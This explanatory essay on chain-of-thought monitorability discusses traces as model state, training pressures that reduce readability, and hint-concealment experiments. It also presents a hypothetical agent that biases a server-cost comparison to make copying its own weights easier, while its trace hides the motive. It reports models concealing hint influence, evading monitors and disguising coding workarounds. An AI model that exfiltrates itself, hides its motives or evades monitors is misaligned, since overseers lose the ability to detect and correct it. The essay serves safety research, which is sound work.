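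### Notes for the next forward pass

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misread traces when they treat them as explanations. It compares a model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. They would write whatever helps them continue after the next reset, so they might leave out most of their calculations or use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

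In computer science, a process's state is the stored information it needs to continue. Levy and colleagues treat the tokens as the model's state. Cached activations add nothing to that state, because the model could recompute them from the text. But a human reader can't recompute them. When Gemma selects a rhyme at a line break, the text and the weights determine which one, but no word written so far reveals it.

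Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems, to show how state differs from explanation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1.$$

For example, $42 = 1\cdot 14 + 1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 2 + 5\cdot 1 + 14\cdot 1$. A program that writes out the sequence needs the earlier numbers to compute the next one, but a reader who didn't know the rule would have to guess it from the numbers.

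The program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so that the text would be 1, 5, 42. Or it could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. The text would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work as well as before, but anyone who took these numbers at face value would get them all wrong. Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace may be incomplete, and that the model may use the words in it differently than we do.

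Many researchers have assumed that the written steps show what the model is doing and why. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used a chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

The Catalan examples show only what is possible. A programmer can easily write a program that shifts its numbers by ten, but a language model would have to learn such a code during training.

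### Why traces are readable anyway

Pretraining gives a model little reason to learn a private code. In the text it learns from, "14" means fourteen, and a sentence that begins with "therefore" usually follows from the one before. The natural language prior comes from these patterns. Levy and colleagues hypothesize that an elaborate code would either go against them or take extra computation that pretraining discourages. The extra computation could matter a lot in a network of limited depth. A model that had to subtract ten from every number before using it would have fewer layers left for the problem itself.

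But later training can weaken the natural language prior. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models rewarded only for their final answers drifted away from readable text. They also describe ways in which training can shape a trace more directly:

- Developers may reward traces for being short or inoffensive. The trace may then reflect the model's actual reasoning less well.
- The same weights produce the trace and the answer. Training the answer to look good can therefore make the trace look good too.
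- Developers may use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, and then fix those tasks. Over many training runs, this could favor models whose cheating the monitor misses.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to these causes. It also mentions work on reasoning traces that accidentally reach the system grading the answers.

GPT-6 Astra shows signs of drift. According to its system card from OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Testers could generally follow its reasoning, but it contained more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. The institute also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

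Astra also became better at controlling what it writes in its trace over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces, and is still looking for the cause.

### A long calculation and a short choice

A fully readable trace can still leave out the model's motive. Take again the hypothetical agent whose goal is to copy its weights to an outside server. Its company asks it whether to buy new servers or rent them. Rented servers would be outside the company's network, which would make the copying easier.

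Buying costs $900,000 at once and $5,000 a month after that. Renting costs $20,000 in the first month, and the bill rises by about 2% a month as the company stores more data. Suppose that each bill depends on the one before in a way that has no shortcut, so the agent has to write the bills out one by one. The result depends on how many months it counts:

| Period | Renting | Buying | Cheaper option |
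|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.04 million | $1.08 million | renting |
| 5 years | $2.28 million | $1.20 million | buying |

Renting has no purchase price, so the agent can tell without calculation that a short comparison period favors renting. It needs only two steps to choose the period, recognizing that renting serves its goal and that a short period makes renting look better. It then writes that it will compare costs over three years, lists 36 correct monthly bills and recommends renting.

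An accountant could check every line of this trace. The trace also shows the choice of three years, but not the reason for it, and few people would ask because three years is an ordinary planning period. A monitor could discover the problem by repeating the calculation for five years, but it would first have to suspect the period.

The agent therefore has to write down steps of its long serial reasoning, but not necessarily the motive behind it. If the agent had to reason at length to arrive at its goal, parts of that reasoning would have to appear in the trace. But if training has already built the goal into the weights, the agent can apply it in a single forward pass, much as it recalls a fact.

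*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between two things a monitor may try to determine, the process (the steps a model took) and the influence (why it gave a certain answer). In the server example, a monitor could describe the process perfectly and still miss the influence.

The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* accepts that hidden information can nudge the choices in a plausible trace, but argues that nudges don't allow complex scheming. A misaligned model that can use its full intelligence only in a monitored trace has much less of it available for pursuing its hidden goal. This is true of our agent up to a point. It can bias a cost comparison, but it can't silently work out a long plan for getting past next year's audit.

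However, small biases could add up over a long task, which may take thousands of forward passes that all use the same weights. If the goal is in the weights, each pass can push in the same direction without any message from the others. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers this possibility for models given a hint about the right answer. The hint might act as a slight bias that builds up along the trace, mostly without being mentioned. To test this, the researchers restart the model from different points in its trace and see how the distribution of final answers changes.

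### Hints that take work to use

Researchers usually test whether a trace reveals what influenced an answer by giving the model a hint, such as the user's guess in the Ouro experiments. Anthropic found that traces omitting a simple hint were on average much longer than traces mentioning it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* thinks this is weak evidence about the cases that matter most. A model can use a simple hint within one forward pass. The commenter hopes to monitor reasoning that is too long for a single pass, such as working out how to act against developers without getting caught.

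Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple hints with ones that take real work. They repeated a 2025 experiment by Google DeepMind, which had tested only Gemini models, on eleven models from six families. Each model answered 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually get right by itself. The questions came in three versions:

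- One version had no hint.
- One had a simple hint, which gave a wrong answer in a label next to the question.
- One had a complex hint, which gave a rule that the model had to compute to find the wrong answer.

Another model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Dhoot and colleagues then calculated

$$\Delta = \text{share of hinted answers with no acknowledgment} - \text{share of the same answers without a hint}.$$

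Both shares are fractions of all the questions. With simple hints, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, $\Delta$ fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest value, 0.17, but it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always acknowledged them.

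The necessity claim predicts this result, but the experiment can't show whether a model ignores a complex hint because it can't work the hint out silently or because it is less willing to follow a hint once it has to reason about it openly. Three of the open models also showed little or no difference between simple and complex hints.

In a second experiment, Dhoot and colleagues used five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty and measured how much more often a model could decode each hint with a trace than without one. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, a trace raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b needed one. Whether a trace is necessary depends on the model as well as the task, so a safety argument that relies on the trace being necessary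 has to be made again for each new model.

Models also tended to write out how they decoded a hint when they could have done it silently. The share of hints followed without any mention was at most 30% for every combination of model and hint type, and it wasn't higher where the trace was unnecessary. Dhoot and colleagues think the models were choosing to write this down and might stop if training penalized it. The second experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models tend to write out their reasoning than about whether they need to.

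Training can change this propensity considerably. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four versions of the open model OLMo-3, saved at successive stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model followed hints most often but was the most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, wrote that the hint disagreed, and then explicitly deferred to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, it followed fewer hints but concealed their influence more often, arguing for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further but didn't make the model more open again. These results come from a single model family.

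*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) shows that a hint the trace never mentions can still change the answer by changing the reasoning that the model writes. In the server example, the agent's goal affects the recommendation through the words "three years". A reader who knows what to look for can find that choice, even though the trace doesn't state the motive.

### Measuring whether people can follow a trace

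*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the readability of a reasoning trace on two measures, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's answer.

They illustrate the scores with a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

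| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| full calculation, starting from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| the full calculation, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| random letters | 0 | 0 |

The German trace gets no points for legibility because the scale measures whether the person who asked the question can read the trace without a translator.

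Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the traces of five models on difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and visual puzzles. They counted only correct answers, because a muddled trace behind a wrong answer may just mean that the model was confused. The averages, as percentages of the highest possible score, were as follows:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
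| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The legibility and coverage scores seem to measure roughly what they should. Legibility dropped sharply when the researchers encoded good traces or rewrote them in an invented language, and coverage dropped when they deleted important steps. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, though Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%. The grader also found some real gaps. For instance, Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess.

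These scores would catch some of the problems that Levy and colleagues describe. A trace that skips steps loses points for coverage, and a reader could not follow a calculation in which every number is off by ten. But a high score doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't reveal the model's motive. The agent's comparison of servers would get full marks on both scales, because a reader could follow it and reach the same recommendation.

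The method also works only on tasks that require a trace, and such tasks are becoming harder to find. Astra can already answer most competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions without writing out its reasoning first. Legible and complete traces on such questions would mostly reflect its habits, because it doesn't need the traces to answer.

Monitoring can fail even when a trace is necessary and readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm.

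### Where Astra's traces fall short

OpenAI tested directly how much a monitor can learn from Astra's traces. Astra did a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated. The score depends on both how often the monitor detects a property, such as cheating, when it is present and how often it correctly reports that it is absent, so a monitor that flags everything scores badly.

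Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, though the gap was smaller for long traces. Most of the overall difference came from Astra's short or empty traces. Monitors that could see Astra's traces still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

Longer traces did not close the gap in two of the tests, one about patients' opinions in health questions and one about destructive actions. A change in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to the change. This resembles the server example, where a detailed calculation leaves out the deciding factor.

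Astra's wording can also make a trace less informative. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, it often described its workaround as a normal way to organize code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

In adversarial tests, Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside text about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehavior that doesn't need a chain of thought ("lower reasoning tasks" in its *Safety overview*, 2026).

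The hint experiments support this inference, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Models can do a growing range of tasks without a chain of thought, and approving a dangerous change to a program may take only one short decision. The inference also applies to whole tasks, even though only some parts of a task may need a chain of thought. For example, the agent has to write down three years of server bills to add them up, but it can decide to count three years instead of five without writing down that decision.
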